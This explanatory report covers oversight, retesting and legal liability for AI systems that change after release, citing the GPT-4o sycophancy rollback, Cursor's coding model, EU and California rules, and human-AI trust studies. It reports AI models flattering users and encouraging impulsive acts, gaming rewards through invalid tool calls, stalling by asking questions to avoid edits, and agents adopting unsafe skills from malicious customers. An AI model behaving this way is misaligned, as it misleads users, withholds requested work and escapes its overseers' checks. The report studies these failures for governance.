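Developers also retrain the models behind these products, sometimes on what users appear to like. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, after two days of monitoring, the company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the harm, and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

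Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, had experts talk to the model, and ran safety tests that mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their reactions with other users'. None of the release tests measured flattery. Some experts said the model felt "slightly off", but the scores were good and users seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it.

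The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The FDA asks device makers to assess planned changes in combination for much the same reason. The A/B test was also a poor safeguard against flattery because it too relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so users who enjoyed flattery would have rated it highly in both training and the test.

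OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let problems of behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

Cursor's coding model also learned from users' reactions. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to benefit from cheating. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas a programmer notices when the work isn't done. This argument is plausible for code that has to run but less convincing for conversation, as GPT-4o's users showed. Jackson and colleagues also say that it depends on the reward capturing what users want.

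Cursor's tests before each release, which included its own benchmark, apparently missed the model's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits. Engineers noticed it when the rate of edits fell. Like bio-creep, a gradual shift of this kind can go undetected when each version is compared with the one before. If Cursor kept up its fastest pace of one version every five hours, it would release about 1,750 versions a year. Cursor is also exploring models tailored to particular organisations, which would leave less evidence about each version.

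### Which changes require a new assessment

Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models have separate duties from providers of high-risk systems, who can plan changes in advance. The European Commission's guidelines say that a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification uses enough computing power. Afdideh and colleagues give the threshold as one-third of the computing power used for the original training. They cite Hacker and Holweg's objection that some techniques can substantially change a model's behaviour with almost no computing power. Notes and skills don't count towards the threshold because they involve no training.

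The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, requires developers that sign it to update their safety report when they have reason to think that a change has materially undermined the case for accepting a model's risks. The code's examples include further training, access to additional tools and serious incidents. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before release. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. An agent that gains powerful tools could therefore trigger a review, but the duty falls on the model's developer, which may never see the memory or skills that a customer's agent accumulates.

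California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires a public report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. It doesn't set a threshold for substantial modification. Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so they largely determine for themselves when a modified model requires a new report.

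OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet both the California act and the EU code. The framework provides for tests before deployment and allows further assessment afterwards. It treats a one-time capability test result as a lower bound, because better software around a model may bring out more ability. OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks might no longer hold, which is close to an assurance case that includes its own weak points.

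The framework concerns very large harms, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company revised ten days before completing the GPT-4o release, also focuses on abilities that could cause severe harm. A flattering chatbot or an agent that leaks one customer's passwords would normally fall outside both frameworks.

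Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also deals with catastrophic risk, setting thresholds for abilities such as helping to make biological weapons or automating AI research. With each model release, Anthropic publishes a system card describing the model's abilities and risks. It also expects to publish a wider risk report every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that independent review is mandatory only when Anthropic has significantly redacted the risk report and the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar. Scheduled reviews happen even if nobody has noticed a change. But the simulated service agent went from safe to unsafe within ten rounds, so a review every three months could easily come too late.

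### A wait between generations

These rules mostly govern whether a change is acceptable and don't limit how quickly changes can follow one another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such a limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, giving outsiders time to examine the stronger model first.

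Anthropic's policy calls for stronger safeguards if the pace of AI progress doubles and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Suppose more computing power and better methods each normally improve training threefold in a year, or ninefold together. At double the pace, a year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). A wait of two or three months would then cover a much larger advance than it would at the normal pace.

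The obvious objection to the wait is competition. According to Anthropic's own policy, if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Amodei wants a law requiring the wait. It would bind his American competitors, but foreign developers could continue unless their governments adopted a similar rule.

A waiting period is also easy to avoid if it applies only to large jumps in capability. In 60 days, a company that updates every five hours could release 288 versions, none much stronger than the one before. The rule would need to depend on how much stronger each version is than the last one that outsiders reviewed.

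### What an approval would have to cover

Whoever approves an agent that changes through use would have to identify the whole system and specify what may change without another review. The table shows one possible scheme.

| Part | What the approval records | What requires new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version | Any change of weights |
| Memory | Who can add notes, what they may contain, and how the agent searches them | A set amount of new material, or a different way of storing or searching it |
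| Tools and skills | Each file, its origin and its test results | A new or rewritten file, or a new model |
| Permissions | The data, accounts and actions available to the agent | Any wider access |
| Update process | Who or what accepts changes, and on what evidence | New tests, new training feedback or new agents sharing a record |

Full retesting would be expensive. *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes* (2026) examines how to decide which stored skills are still worth using after the model changes. Testing each skill afresh takes two to four model requests per task, so an operator with 50 skills and 200 test tasks for each would need 20,000 to 40,000 requests every time the model changed. Another method gives the new model the evidence the old one gathered and needs only one request per task. In three of the paper's four settings, keeping the old decisions worked as well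 as the best possible choice, but in the fourth, some of the old skills now hurt performance.

Memory needs a different kind of test because it grows continually. The operator could save copies of the memory at set sizes and give the agent the same requests with each copy, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did. If the agent works in a team, some tests should include other agents' mistakes, marked as accepted in some cases and rejected in others. Vaid suggests marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

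Permissions are the most dependable of the five controls because they can still apply whatever the agent has learned. An agent that cannot send files outside the company cannot leak them by following a bad skill. Runtime limits on aircraft rely on the same reasoning. For this to work, the agent must be unable to widen its own access. Permissions also expire, and an agent that has turned last month's exception into a skill may keep applying it. *DelegateEval* (2026) recommends storing a contact's one-time permission as current information that the agent can look up and update, rather than as a lasting rule. It also recommends testing what happens after someone withdraws permission to use training material.

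A rollback has to restore all of an agent's parts together. If an operator returns to an earlier model but leaves an unsafe skill in the library, the earlier model may follow it too. Other agents may have copied the skill, so the operator also needs a record of the copies.

No single company is likely to hold all this information. The developer knows the weights, the business running the agent controls its tools and permissions, and users supply much of its memory. Even a business that documents everything it controls may be unable to fill in the table's first row, because providers sometimes change hosted models without announcing it.

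## Human oversight and legal responsibility

People who supervise a system every day learn when to trust it, and an unannounced update can make that knowledge wrong. In September 2023, after Tesla released a new version of its driver-assistance software, one owner's car swerved towards a highway median at high speed and the driver had to take over. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) write in *What Lies Beneath?* that several other drivers reported similar trouble and could not tell what had changed.

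### How a better model can make a worse team

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will have to return to hospital. The software is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor is more likely to act on these mistakes, even though there are fewer of them.

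To test this, Bansal and colleagues hired online workers to play a game. Each worker inspected 150 objects with the help of an AI called Marvin and decided whether each object was defective. The right answers were random, so nobody could become good at the task itself. The workers could only learn when Marvin was wrong, for example whenever an object was both blue and square. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. The worker could instead choose a perfect check, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who accepted every answer would on average earn

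0.80 × 4 − 0.20 × 16 = 0 cents

Halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers the rule describing its mistakes stayed the same, and for others it narrowed, for example from blue squares to small blue squares. A third group got a version that made mistakes on objects the old version got right. Workers did better after an update that added no new mistakes. The third group did worse than they would have done with no update, because they had to relearn when to trust Marvin.

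The payments show how large the effect can be. Suppose a worker knows the old pattern perfectly and checks the 20 objects in every 100 that Marvin gets wrong. After the update Marvin makes 15 mistakes, and in the worst case all of them are among the 80 objects the worker still accepts without checking. Earnings per 100 objects are then:

- before the update: 80 × 4 = 320 cents
- after the update, with the old habits: 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents
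- after learning the new pattern: 85 × 4 = 340 cents

The worker loses 300 cents per 100 objects until the new pattern becomes clear, and then gains 20 cents per 100. Most of the loss comes from the heavy penalty for accepting a wrong answer, which Bansal and colleagues set to imitate high-stakes work. If a system is updated often enough, its users may never reach the gain.

### The price of compatibility

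Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what users have learned:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

An update's compatibility score is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new mistakes. Researchers trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, using 200 examples for the old version and 5,000 for the new one. The new version always ranked cases better, but the compatibility scores were 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new version was wrong in 60% of the cases that the old one had got right. Few real updates replace a model trained on 200 examples, so scores in practice are probably higher.

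A high compatibility score can still hide a serious problem. In the doctor's case, compatibility is 93/95, or about 0.98, even if every mistake by the new version is a new one. The score is high because it covers all patients, while the new mistakes are concentrated in the group she no longer checks. A developer should therefore also calculate the score separately for the cases that users trust most.

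Ordinary training penalizes an error the same way whether or not the old version got that case right. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty, weighted by λ, for errors on cases that the old version got right. When λ = 1, these errors count twice as much as any others. A higher λ makes the update more compatible but leaves it less free to fit new data. In all three fields, developers could gain some compatibility while losing little predictive performance, but the loss grew steeply as they approached a perfect compatibility score.

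*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tried to improve this trade-off by tailoring updates to each user. In one test, three of the eight variants made the trade-off worse on average.

In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) adds that an update kept close to the old version may correct less of the drift that made it necessary. The paper also notes that calculating the score requires known correct answers, but medicine has no universally accepted test for sepsis.

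### Users who did not notice

Later research has not always found a drop in performance. Mohanty and colleagues asked 252 participants to identify people in American Civil War photographs with the help of facial recognition. In each of eight rounds, the software used either an old model or a much more accurate new one, chosen at random. After every round but the first, participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous round.

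Users correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.9% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where the model had changed and in 62% of those where it had not. Even so, they rated the new model as more accurate on average, without knowing which one they were using.

With the new model, participants found 63% of the correct matches in their search results, up from 56%. About 81% of their identifications were correct, as before. The large technical improvement therefore helped the team only slightly, but did no harm. This is consistent with the earlier experiment, because participants could compare two faces for themselves, whereas Marvin's partners had only their memory of its mistakes. The model also changed too often for anyone to form firm habits. The risk seems greatest where a supervisor has long experience with one version and no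 quick way to check an answer.

Telling people about a change does not guarantee that they will understand it. In a second study, ten regular users of a photo-identification website could switch between the old and new models for two weeks. They preferred the new model for 54 photos and the old one for 27. They also developed conflicting theories about how each model worked. One user thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time.

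*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. In others, simply announcing an update helped restore trust after a failure. That is useful if the update fixed the fault, but otherwise the announcement could lead users to trust a system that is still faulty.

### What a supervisor needs

Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where even experts cannot tell why a new version of a system answers differently from the old one. The same problem can arise for a doctor who works at two hospitals that have each retrained their own copy of the same software. The doctor may enter identical symptoms at each and get different diagnoses, without knowing which to believe.

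One objection is that human experts change their minds too, and medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing the reasons. Hatherley replies that a colleague can answer questions about the change, and that one expert affects far fewer decisions than a widely used model. This reply is persuasive for a sepsis alarm but less so for a language model, which can also answer questions about itself, though its explanation may not be the real reason for its behaviour.

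A supervisor first needs notice of each change. Hatherley suggests "update cards" that describe the new version's performance, training population, limits and biases, but thinks they become impractical if a system changes every other day. General figures may also help little with a particular patient. The most useful notice would probably describe the kinds of cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues warn that developers often cannot summarise such changes in terms people understand.

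Supervisors also need practice with the new version. A developer that compares the old and new versions on logged cases already knows which cases they handle differently. If there are 30 of these, supervisors could work through them in an hour or two before the update goes live. They could not do this several times a day, which is a reason to group updates together even when automatic tests could keep up with more frequent ones.

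Logs make it possible to investigate mistakes. For each decision, the log should record the system's version, the inputs, the output and what the person overseeing it did. If the system learns in operation, the operator also needs saved copies of it and a record of the data that changed it. The EU AI Act sets a minimum of six months for keeping the automatic logs of high-risk systems. That may be too short, because an injured person can have three years to sue after discovering the damage, its cause and who is liable.

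A named person must be able to stop the system or roll it back. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The person on duty also needs a tested switch that works immediately. OpenAI took about a day to fully roll back a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, which would be far too long for a faulty hospital alarm.

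### Reward Reports

An investigator may also need to know what the developer was training the system to do. Model cards document a trained model, and datasheets document its data. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed a third kind of document, written before deployment, about the reward that a system learns to maximise. Gilbert and colleagues developed the format in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). One of their examples covers BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022 and hoped to improve with feedback from users.

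The template begins with the system's owner, a contact for feedback and the reward's start and end dates. The owner then states the purpose and how far ahead the system should plan, and explains why a system that keeps learning is better than a fixed model or hand-written rules.

If Cursor had written such a report for its coding model, a careful reader might have spotted the gap in the reward that led to invalid tool calls. But such problems are easier to see in hindsight, and the company would be reporting on itself. Dated entries would still let an outsider match a change in the model's behaviour to a change in the reward.

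### Europe's new liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates the law on defective products for software that changes after sale. It applies to products that first go on the market or into service on or after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts deciding this must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within their control. A manufacturer has control while it can supply updates, even if it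 doesn't supply any.

Suppose a sepsis alarm is safe when a hospital buys it, but an update makes it miss a patient. The manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that the original version was safe. If the hospital substantially modifies the alarm without the manufacturer's consent and puts it back into service, the hospital takes on a manufacturer's liability. If the manufacturer authorised the retraining, the change remains within its control.

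The case is harder when a device learns on its own and the manufacturer cannot update it remotely. The manufacturer might argue that the defect developed after the sale and outside its control. The patient could reply that the device was already defective when sold because it could learn something dangerous. The wording on continued learning supports the patient, but no court has yet had a chance to rule on the question.

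Manufacturers can also argue that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. If a product remains under their control, the defect must have been undiscoverable throughout that period, so this defence is unlikely to cover a fault that ordinary monitoring would have revealed. Member states may restrict the defence, and Finland plans to keep excluding it.

The directive also helps claimants prove a defect. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to do so. The order covers only evidence that the company has, so a company that kept no copy of last month's version of its system might avoid the presumption. The claimant could then rely on another rule, under which the court presumes a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively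 difficult to prove. The company may try to rebut either presumption.

Member states have been slow to write the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm update, found in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person normally cannot sue a private company under the directive itself, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

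The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's terms, which leave customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent. The directive would also not cover any financial loss from the office assistant's promise of £20,000 to a departing employee. Claims for such losses depend on contracts and national law.

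Harm during testing may also fall outside product liability law, because a manufacturer is not liable for a product it has neither marketed nor put into service. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that recent incidents with AI agents, some of them before commercial release, have renewed calls for separate AI liability rules. The EU has withdrawn an earlier proposal for such rules, and its lawmakers were divided in October over whether to revive them, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

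American product liability is mostly state law. Many courts follow the American Law Institute's Restatement of Torts and judge whether a product was defective when it was sold or distributed. Someone harmed by behaviour a system learned later may therefore have to argue that the original design was unsafe because it allowed such learning, or that the company was negligent in updating it or failing to warn users. Courts have disagreed over whether software is a product. For medical devices with premarket approval, federal law blocks many state claims. However, claimants have broad rights to obtain a company's documents before trial, which could include its records of updates.

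### Does learning leave nobody responsible?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We usually hold people responsible for a machine if they can predict and control what it does. When a machine changes its own rules through experience, neither its maker nor its operator may have enough control over a particular action to deserve blame for it. On this view, it is unfair to blame the programmer for something the machine learned from strangers, but unacceptable to blame nobody.

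One reply is that whoever permits the learning is responsible for it. Microsoft chose to let strangers shape what its chatbot Tay said, and it could switch Tay off, even though nobody at the company chose the chatbot's racist posts. The company could foresee that people might abuse that freedom without predicting any particular post. Similarly, a dog's owner can know that the dog might bite without knowing whom or when.

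The reply is convincing when one organisation builds, trains and runs the system. It is less convincing when an agent learns an unsafe skill from a malicious customer, because several parties contributed to the result. The model's developer made the agent able to learn, the business using it switched on the memory, and the customer supplied the skill. EU law partly solves this for injured people, who can claim the full amount from any one of several liable companies. That company can then seek contributions from the others, but none of them can reduce what they owe the victim by blaming the customer.

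Compensation does not settle who deserves blame. A company might limit what its system can learn, test it well and watch it closely, and the system might still injure someone in a way that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Perhaps nobody is to blame in such a case, as can be true of a death during careful surgery. Learning makes these cases more common and harder to investigate, but they are not a new kind of moral problem. In most failures documented so far, however, someone had chosen the reward, allowed the data in or released the version.

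Another danger is blaming the wrong person. A nurse who has relied on a sepsis alarm for years might miss a case of sepsis the week after an unannounced update. Because she made the last decision, an inquiry may start with her. But if the hospital had named her as the alarm's supervisor without telling her about updates or letting her switch it off, she had no real chance to prevent the mistake.
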